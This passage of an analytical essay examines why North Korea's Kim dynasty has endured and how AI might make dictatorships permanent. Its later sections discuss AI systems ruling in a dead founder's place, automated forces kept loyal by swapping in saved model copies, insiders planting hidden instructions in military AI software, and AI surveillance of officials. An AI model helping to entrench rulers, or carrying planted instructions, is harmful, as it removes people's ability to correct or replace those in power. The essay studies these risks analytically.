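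Other regimes have lasted without hereditary succession. Song and Wright count four dictatorships that survived for more than 70 years before ending, in Mexico, Mongolia, the Soviet Union and South Africa. None was a dynasty. Mexico's ruling party replaced its president every six years. The Communist parties of China and Vietnam are still in power, and Song and Wright conclude that personal rule became permanent in North Korea but not in those two countries. Denney (2014), in *Svoliking in the High Grass*, applies the usual explanation for such parties to North Korea, which is that officials spend years building party careers and lose what they have built if the party falls. That would give them a reason to keep the party in power whichever family its leader came from.

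A Communist regime can survive without inheritance, but it might need inheritance to stay totalitarian. China relaxed its control after Mao, and the Kims did not. That comparison supports this view, but it covers only one dynasty and a handful of ruling parties, whose countries also differed from North Korea in isolation, size and foreign support.

Caplan's own view of heredity implies that a third-generation heir should be fairly mild, because he thinks inheritance selects for ruthlessness least of all. In the exchange with readers on Econlib, he argued that revolutions produce the worst dictators because they select for bloodthirsty true believers who take risks. He said stable regimes attract "slightly squeamish risk-averse opportunists", who greatly outnumber the believers after two generations. Chiang Ching-kuo is a reasonable example of a mild heir. Kim Jong Un had his uncle executed,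 and his ruthlessness may reflect the Kims' practice of choosing among competing relatives. A timid heir can also preserve a brutal system if he is more afraid of changing it than of running it.

### What else kept the Kims in power

The regime's total lifespan is more unusual than its two handovers. Tyson Roberts, writing for Good Authority, calculates that about 6% of personal dictatorships and 3% of party dictatorships fail each year. At constant rates, a party regime would have about a 9% chance of lasting 78 years, and a personal one less than 1%. A few regimes will last a long time by luck, and writers chose to study North Korea because it had lasted. But a good explanation has to cover the years between successions, when the family had no heir to install.

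*Pyongyang's Survival Strategy* (Byman and Lind, 2010) explains the regime's survival by methods common to many dictatorships. To prevent a revolt, the party runs every organisation, so opponents have no independent church, union or student group in which to meet. Propaganda presents the Kims as parents protecting a pure nation from foreigners. An official watches each neighbourhood group of 30 to 50 families, and the state may imprison a suspect's relatives too.

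Coups require different precautions. Byman and Lind estimate that the leader has to satisfy an elite of 200 to 5,000 officers, party officials and bureaucrats. He gives them better food, homes in Pyongyang, imported luxuries and access to foreign currency. Several security agencies spy on the elite and report to him separately, while special units with their own tanks guard him and the capital against the regular army.

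Foreign aid has helped to sustain the regime. Byman and Lind estimated that North Korea's "nuclear extortion" had brought in over $6 billion in aid from South Korea, the United States, China and Japan since the late 1990s. China was also sending about 50,000 tons of oil a month. It wanted to prevent a collapse, which could bring refugees, loose nuclear weapons and a clash with American forces. At home, nuclear weapons gave prestige to an army with hungry soldiers and obsolete tanks.

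Byman and Lind raise a serious objection to their own account. Only strong regimes may be able to operate such a system, which would make it a sign of strength rather than a cause. They reply that informers and divided security forces plainly make opposition harder, which seems right, but they do not claim to measure how much each method contributes.

North Korea's history can rule out some simple explanations, because a few of the possible causes changed over time:

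| Possible cause | What happened | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet aid | It ended with the Soviet collapse | The regime could survive without it |
| State rationing | It largely broke down in the 1990s | The regime could survive without feeding most people |
| A tested nuclear weapon | The first test came in 2006 | It cannot explain the 1994 succession |
| Chinese support | It continued in varying amounts | Its effect is hard to isolate |
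| Family rule, police terror and isolation | All were present at both successions | North Korea alone cannot separate them |

Albania offers slight evidence on whether isolation alone could explain the regime's survival. Enver Hoxha closed the country off and chose a successor from outside his family. Communist rule ended within seven years of his death in 1985, so isolation was not enough to preserve it there. But Albania had no patron like China, and its neighbours in eastern Europe were overthrowing their own Communist governments at the time.

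Family rule also overlaps with the regime's other methods of staying in power. Byman and Lind count appointing relatives to security posts among the precautions against a coup. In 2010 they warned that Kim Jong Il had not prepared properly for his succession, and that if he died suddenly, the security forces might not know whose orders to follow. He died the next year, and the security forces obeyed his son. Either the hurried preparation was sufficient, or the rest of the system was strong enough to keep an inexperienced heir in power.

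### Whether the system stayed totalitarian

The famine of the mid-1990s did more than anything else to loosen the state's control. Byman and Lind put the deaths at more than a million, while World Politics Review's *One-Family Rule* gives a range from hundreds of thousands to millions. The regime protected Pyongyang and concentrated the hunger in provinces where it had sent people it considered disloyal. No revolt followed, but people whose rations had stopped had to trade to eat. They bribed guards, crossed into China and brought back recordings of South Korean television.

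In 2006 Scobell called North Korea's system "eroding" totalitarianism. Kim Jong Il still had nearly absolute power and the security agencies still worked, but central planning had decayed and people could often evade the police by paying bribes. Scobell also thought official ideology was shifting from transforming society to reviving the economy and keeping the regime in power. By Caplan's definition of totalitarianism, this ideological shift matters more than the decay of central planning.

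The state later regained some of the control it had lost. It reversed its limited economic reforms in the late 2000s. In January 2020 it closed the border because of the pandemic, and the closure also stopped smugglers and people trying to leave. In 2023 it passed a law to eliminate South Korean vocabulary from everyday speech. In a September 2025 report that drew on more than 300 interviews with people who had left the country, the UN human rights office concluded that state control had tightened in all parts of life over the previous decade. It found wider use of the death penalty and more surveillance, including of phones.

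Lee (2024), in *The Hollowing Out of Kim Jong Un's North Korea*, interprets the crackdown as a sign of weakness. He argues that the dynasty is breaking down slowly and irreversibly, though he does not expect it to collapse soon. The state spends 25 to 30% of its output on defence and cannot feed its people, so they depend on markets. Young people worship the Kims without conviction. Even teachers use South Korean expressions in class without noticing, according to a source in North Korea's education system.

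Lee cites a South Korean government survey of 6,300 defectors interviewed between 2013 and 2022. Some 23% said they had watched South Korean dramas or films, while only 8.4% of those who had arrived before 2000 had seen any foreign ones. But 71% said surveillance and social control had become stronger under Kim Jong Un. Belief may have weakened while coercion increased, though people who risked their lives to leave probably believed less than those who stayed. The survey also provides little evidence about the years after the border closed, since so few people could get out.

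The case that the state has restored control is stronger for policing and the media than for the economy or private beliefs. Still, a government that punishes people for their choice of words is trying to do more than prevent a rebellion. The first step of the argument therefore holds in a weaker form, which is that North Korea's totalitarianism decayed and then partly recovered. The recovery came under a third-generation heir, by which time Caplan would expect opportunists to have replaced the believers.

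### Durability, stability and the forecasts of collapse

In his 2012 post on Bet On It, Caplan used North Korea to question the "stationary bandit" model, in which a ruler who expects to keep power has a selfish reason to make his country richer, since he can then take more from it. The Kims had kept power for 64 years, and their country was still poor. Caplan argued that the model requires stability, meaning the ability to survive many kinds of disturbance, and that the Kims had shown only durability. They had survived the Korean War, the loss of Soviet subsidies and the deaths of two leaders, but they had never risked serious reform, so neither they nor anyone else knew whether they could survive it.

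A ruler who inherits power knows one way to hold it, and for all he knows it is the only one. Even a 10% chance that reform would destroy the regime is a strong reason to avoid reform. On this account, the dynasty's rigidity may come from fear, and its long survival is weak evidence of how it would cope with an unfamiliar shock.

However, people who predicted the regime's end have a poor record. In 1997 the commander of US forces in Korea said that the North would "disintegrate", and a team of American officials and outside experts expected it to collapse within five years. In 2003 the US deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, described the country as "teetering on the edge of economic collapse". Byman and Lind collected these forecasts to show how often outsiders had underestimated the regime.

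In 2006 Scobell judged the regime stable for the moment but thought its totalitarianism was unlikely to survive another change of leader. In *Projecting Pyongyang* (2008), he went further and assumed the regime would eventually collapse, reasoning that totalitarian regimes have a limited lifespan. He compared several possible futures and found the closest match in Cuba, which had combined piecemeal reforms with political stagnation. He wrote that the collapse had already begun and could take a decade or more.

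Eighteen years later, that forecast is hard to test, because a collapse that can take any length of time is compatible with almost any record of survival. The 2006 prediction is easier to check. Kim Jong Un inherited power in 2011 and tightened many of the controls that Scobell had seen eroding. Scobell had inferred the limited lifespan from the same few regimes that Caplan relied on, and he acknowledged that North Korea had already outlasted all the others.

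## North Korea in arguments about AI and permanent dictatorship

Writers who worry that AI could make a dictatorship permanent mention North Korea less often than one might expect. They argue mostly from what AI will be able to do. When they mention the Kims, it is usually to show how long a regime can last without AI.

### Who uses the example

*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, an 80,000 Hours guide for people choosing a career, lists the Nazis as holding power for 12 years, the Soviets for 79, and the Kim dynasty for "76 years and counting". It then concludes that all such regimes have fallen to some mix of outside enemies, internal resistance and failed succession, but the Kim dynasty is still in power. The Soviet figure is also too high. Communists ruled for 74 years, from 1917 to 1991, so the Kims have already outlasted them. The history does support the guide's weaker claim that no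 oppressive regime has entrenched itself in unchanging form for more than about a century.

The guide also repeats an anecdote about Kim Il Sung from *What We Owe the Future*, a 2022 book by the philosopher William MacAskill. Kim spent public money on longevity research and received blood transfusions from young Koreans. The passage also mentions Chinese emperors who drank immortality elixirs and Kazakhstan's Nursultan Nazarbayev, who spent millions on longevity research that reportedly produced a yogurt drink. The anecdote is evidence that some dictators would like to rule forever. It has no bearing on whether hereditary succession works, since Kim was trying to delay his son's succession by living longer.

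80,000 Hours puts the risk of stable totalitarianism over the next century at about 0.3%. It multiplies a 25% chance that technology makes entrenchment possible, a 25% chance that someone tries it, and a 5% chance that they gain a decisive advantage over their rivals and succeed. North Korea is relevant only to the 5%, and only to the part about entrenching a regime, because the Kims have kept power at home without any advantage over their rivals. The guide also describes a future in which "one country is lost" to a government that buys, copies or steals the technology it needs. The 5% fits that scenario badly, since a government can entrench itself at home without defeating anyone. Someone impressed by North Korea could reasonably put the chance of losing one country well above 0.3% without raising their estimate for the whole world.

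Some writers on lock-in cite North Korea as an existing example. That is fair if lock-in only means that something harmful stays the same for a long time. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) uses a stricter definition, under which a feature of the world is locked in once most of the uncertainty about its long-run outcome is gone. North Korea does not come close to meeting this definition, since foreign intelligence agencies are still unsure who its next leader will be.

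Finnveden and colleagues make their own case without North Korea, using Nazi Germany, the Aztec empire, the Soviet Union and China as examples of regimes that fell or changed. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, also discuss concentrated power and lock-in without mentioning the Kims. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, study six AI systems used for policing, surveillance and war in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. None of these three arguments would have to change if North Korea turned out to be a misleading example.

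### A machine in place of an heir

Finnveden and colleagues assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. They argue that AGI would let people store a detailed set of goals without losing any information, and build institutions, staffed by AI systems, that would pursue those goals until someone outside stopped them. They also argue that such an institution could last for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers backed it. They say little about how likely people are to do these things.

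The first claim relies on error correction. Suppose that a stored digit has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted. If a computer keeps three copies and goes with the majority, it gets the digit wrong only when at least two copies fail:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

That is about one error in 3,400, or about one in 100,000 with five copies. These figures hold only if the copies fail independently, so Finnveden and colleagues would also spread them across the world to prevent a single earthquake or fire from destroying them all.

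Kim Il Sung could only pass his commitment to the system on to one son, who had his own interests, and he could not check the result after he died.

Kim Il Sung left a great deal of writing, but texts are a weak way to control the future. Finnveden and colleagues point out that nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would think of a modern moral dilemma. Nobody can consult Kim Il Sung either, which benefits his heirs. His grandson Kim Jong Un revised the Ten Principles in 2013 and relaxed the state's hostility to consumer goods, and Kim Il Sung could not object. A stored mind, whether a copy of the ruler's own brain or an AI trained at length on his views, could answer new questions as they came up, which would make it much harder for an heir to change the founder's policy while praising him.

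### Machines in place of loyal staff

An heir also needs people who will obey him. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that even dictators depend on supporters, who can abandon them. They argue that a ruler whose army and police were drones and robots would need supporters much less. To keep the machines loyal, he could save a copy of an AI model that had proved reliable and keep replacing the working versions with copies of it.

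Finnveden and colleagues divide rebellions into those that the regime's own forces start or tolerate, and those that succeed even though the forces resist. Automating those forces would end the first kind if the machines were truly aligned with the regime's goals. The second kind would become hopeless once the regime was far stronger than its population.

Finnveden and colleagues also consider assigning an AI system to watch every person all the time. They estimate that in 2022, hardware roughly equal to a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent. For North Korea's roughly 26 million people, that comes to about $2.3 trillion a year, many times what the country produces. But the price of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade, and one decade at the faster rate would cut the cost to under $8 billion a year. They doubt that a dominant government would need to watch people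 this closely.

Compared with what the Kims had to do, the proposal looks like this:

| What the Kims had to do | What AI might do instead | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Find a relative who would keep the system | Store the ruler's goals in a system that does not age | The designers may get the goals wrong |
| Trust the heir not to take over early | Run a system with no ambitions of its own | The ruler cannot be sure that it has none |
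| Promote officials who owed their careers to the succession | Use police and soldiers that obey automatically | Whoever controls the software controls the force |
| Remove rival relatives and generals | Watch everyone who could organise a coup | Engineers with access become the new rivals |
| Deter foreign enemies | Build better weapons | Foreign enemies have AI too |

The table combines an army that obeys whoever is in charge with an AI system that is itself in charge and keeps pursuing the dead ruler's goals. These two proposals would affect a succession very differently.

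An army of obedient machines does not solve the succession problem, because someone still has to inherit the right to command it. It might even make an heir more likely to change course. Khrushchev's colleagues were able to remove him, and Kim Jong Il had to keep his father's old comrades content. An heir whose soldiers were machines could ignore such people, whether he wanted to kill more of his subjects or to open the border. Caplan argues that totalitarian rule usually ends because a new leader loses the will to continue it. If he is right, giving the new leader more freedom puts the system at risk.

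Only an AI system that itself ruled would remove that risk, and a dictator has good reasons not to create one. He would have to give it control of the army while he was alive, or trust his subordinates to do so after his death. Kim Jong Il put off choosing even a human heir until he had a stroke. Finnveden and colleagues accept that almost nobody may want to build an institution whose goals they could not later change. They add that a ruler could reach that point gradually, by first making his regime safe for a few decades and then extending the period.

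MacAskill and Moorhouse also warn that automated forces could make coups easier. An enemy might take over the forces through a cyberattack, or an insider might plant hidden instructions in their software. North Korea's inner circle now includes generals, party secretaries and security chiefs who watch one another. An automated regime might have a much smaller inner circle, limited to the people who can alter the software, and each of them would be more dangerous to the ruler.

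The other proposed way to avoid succession is to extend dictators' lives. Finnveden and colleagues cite Anders Sandberg's estimate that an end to ageing would lengthen the average dictator's rule by only four years. But Kim Il Sung and Kim Jong Il both ruled until they died of natural causes, so they would probably have gained much more.

### Extrapolating from two successions

Without any help from AI, how far into the future does the Kims' record allow anyone to project? A simple calculation gives an idea. Assume that the regime has the same chance, p, of surviving each succession, and that before seeing any evidence we consider every value of p between 0 and 1 equally likely. After two survivals, the values near 1 have become more plausible, and the probability density for p is 3p². The chance of surviving n more successions is then:

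∫₀¹ pⁿ × 3p² dp = 3 / (n + 3)

This gives a 75% chance that the dynasty survives the next succession, a 23% chance that it survives the next ten, and a 7% chance that it survives the next forty. At 25 years per reign, forty successions would take about a thousand years.

Nearly all of the 7% chance of surviving forty successions comes from the possibility that p is very close to 1. If p were known to be exactly 75%, the chance would be about one in 100,000. Two successes are little evidence for or against a value of p very close to 1, so the answer depends heavily on the starting assumption. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative that gives more weight to values near 0 and 1, raises the figure for forty successions to about 23%.

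The calculation also leaves out the regimes that failed. People discuss North Korea in this context because it survived. If the Soviet Union had stayed Stalinist and North Korea had liberalised in 1994, they would be discussing the Soviet Union. To correct for this, suppose that all totalitarian regimes share the same p, and add one failure for the Soviet Union after Stalin and one for China after Mao. The chance of surviving n more successions becomes 60 / ((n + 3)(n + 4)(n + 5)).

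| Further successions | North Korea alone | With the Soviet and Chinese failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 50% |
| 10 | 23% | 2.2% |
| 40 | 7% | 0.07% |

The right-hand column is too low if the Kims have found a method that the others lacked. The choice between the columns therefore depends on whether inheritance explains the regime's survival, and the evidence on that is weak. Both columns also leave out the wars, revolts and coups that can end a regime between successions, so both are too high.

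None of these figures applies to a regime run by AI. The claim is that AI would raise p or end successions, and neither effect can be tested using the Kims' record.

### Surveillance

In his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Caplan doubted that better surveillance would make a totalitarian regime last longer. He noted that after Stalin, jailing a few thousand dissidents a year was enough to keep the Soviet population afraid.

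North Korea's history partly supports him. Kim Il Sung died before ordinary North Koreans had mobile phones. In 2025 the UN human rights office reported that surveillance, including the monitoring of phones, had grown over the previous decade, which was after Kim Jong Un inherited power. Phone surveillance therefore doesn't explain either handover. The next succession will be the first chance to see whether it makes a difference.

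AI could help a dictatorship keep its people isolated, which Caplan's argument overlooks. North Korea monitors phones partly to keep out foreign films, music and slang, as well as to catch people plotting against the state. Caplan argues that knowledge of richer and freer countries corrupts future leaders. A state that can check what is on every phone can keep up its isolation even when smuggling is easy. But this protects the regime from ordinary citizens and junior officials, and the heir may be exempt. Kim Jong Un went to school in Switzerland, and he still tightened the controls after he came to power.

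AI has also dramatically reduced the money and labour that mass surveillance requires, according to Sania and colleagues. The saving in labour may matter more to a dictator than the saving in money, because he has to keep his informers and censors loyal. More accurate surveillance could also spare his supporters from persecution. Caplan observed in one of his Econlib posts on Orwell that real totalitarian regimes heavily persecute even their loyal followers.

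The economist Robin Hanson (2021), in *Will tech help totalitarians?*, focuses on surveillance inside the government. He argues that governments fall when enough of the people with potential military power coordinate against them. A totalitarian government therefore places spies among the public, and even more among its own officials. AI that could read officials' messages or detect their lies would help the government find hidden sceptics in the party, the danger that Caplan takes most seriously.

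But a lie detector might not have caught Gorbachev. Caplan argues on Econlib that Gorbachev did not realise how dangerous his reforms were until only mass murder could have kept him in power. A test that can expose a man who plans to betray the system is no use against one who sincerely expects his reforms to save it. Once he is the leader, he also decides who takes the test and can exempt himself.

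### Whether the goals would stay fixed

Hanson has also objected to MacAskill's account of lock-in, arguing that immortality is not enough to keep values stable. A dictator who lived for a thousand years would keep having experiences and might come to want something quite different. This is a strong objection to the idea that life extension would keep a dictator's values stable, since Finnveden and colleagues themselves list age, physical condition, social pressure and new arguments among the things that change people's goals.

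The objection is weaker against an AI ruler but still has some force. Error correction keeps stored data intact, but a system that governs a country also has to learn, and learning could alter its goals. Finnveden and colleagues propose safeguards against this. For an important decision, the institution could start up fresh copies of the original system, brief each one differently and compare their answers. Copies that had learned less could supervise those that had learned more. The institution could also ban lines of argument that kept causing trouble or, in the extreme case, halt all philosophical and technological progress.

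Finnveden and colleagues admit that they cannot identify and rule out every source of drift. They are most confident about a civilisation that stays on Earth and is willing to stagnate. They also expect a dominant institution to find it easier to give AI the right goals, because it could forbid everyone else from building better systems and so could use slow, inefficient methods itself. If North Korea chose a slow but dependable AI ruler, it could not stop its neighbours from using faster ones.

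### The world outside

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a country with a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology might use it to subdue the rest of the world. Caplan replied in his footnote on AI that this was highly implausible, because modern communications would spread the breakthrough before the first country could exploit it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse give a reason to doubt that. If the growth rate keeps rising, a small lead becomes a large one. In their toy model, an economy's size at time t is e^(t²), and one country is a single period ahead of another on the same path. The ratio between the two economies is then e^(2t+1), which is about 20 at t = 1 and about 150 at t = 2. The follower would fall further behind even if it knew everything the leader knew one period ago.

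If AI spreads quickly, North Korea can copy or steal it, but South Korea, Japan and the United States will have it too. If one country gets far ahead, that country will not be North Korea. The strongest claims in *AGI and Lock-in* are about an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance, which North Korea would not have in either case. A small state could at most build institutions that last "until an external source stops them".

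Finnveden and colleagues' example of such an outside shock is the American fleet that arrived in Japan in 1853. Japan had almost entirely given up guns while it was isolated, and the government then set about rearming. AI could make isolation far more damaging than it was for Japan. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years, and a country that missed those years would be a century behind.

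The historian Fyodor Tertitskiy, interviewed for El Podcast's *How North Korea's Dictatorship Endures*, counts nuclear weapons among the reasons for the regime's survival, along with isolation, terror and rewards for the elite. Caplan has also come to take the weapons seriously, saying on the Utilitarian Podcast that the regime had cut out almost all external pressure and that its arsenal might give it "near immortality". This is the closest he comes to using North Korea as evidence for permanent dictatorship, and he attributes the regime's survival to isolation and nuclear weapons, without mentioning hereditary succession.

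However, a nuclear deterrent works only as long as nobody can disable it. If AI compressed a century of military research into a decade, that research could produce ways to find or intercept North Korea's missiles. The weapons also cannot stop a future leader from changing the system.
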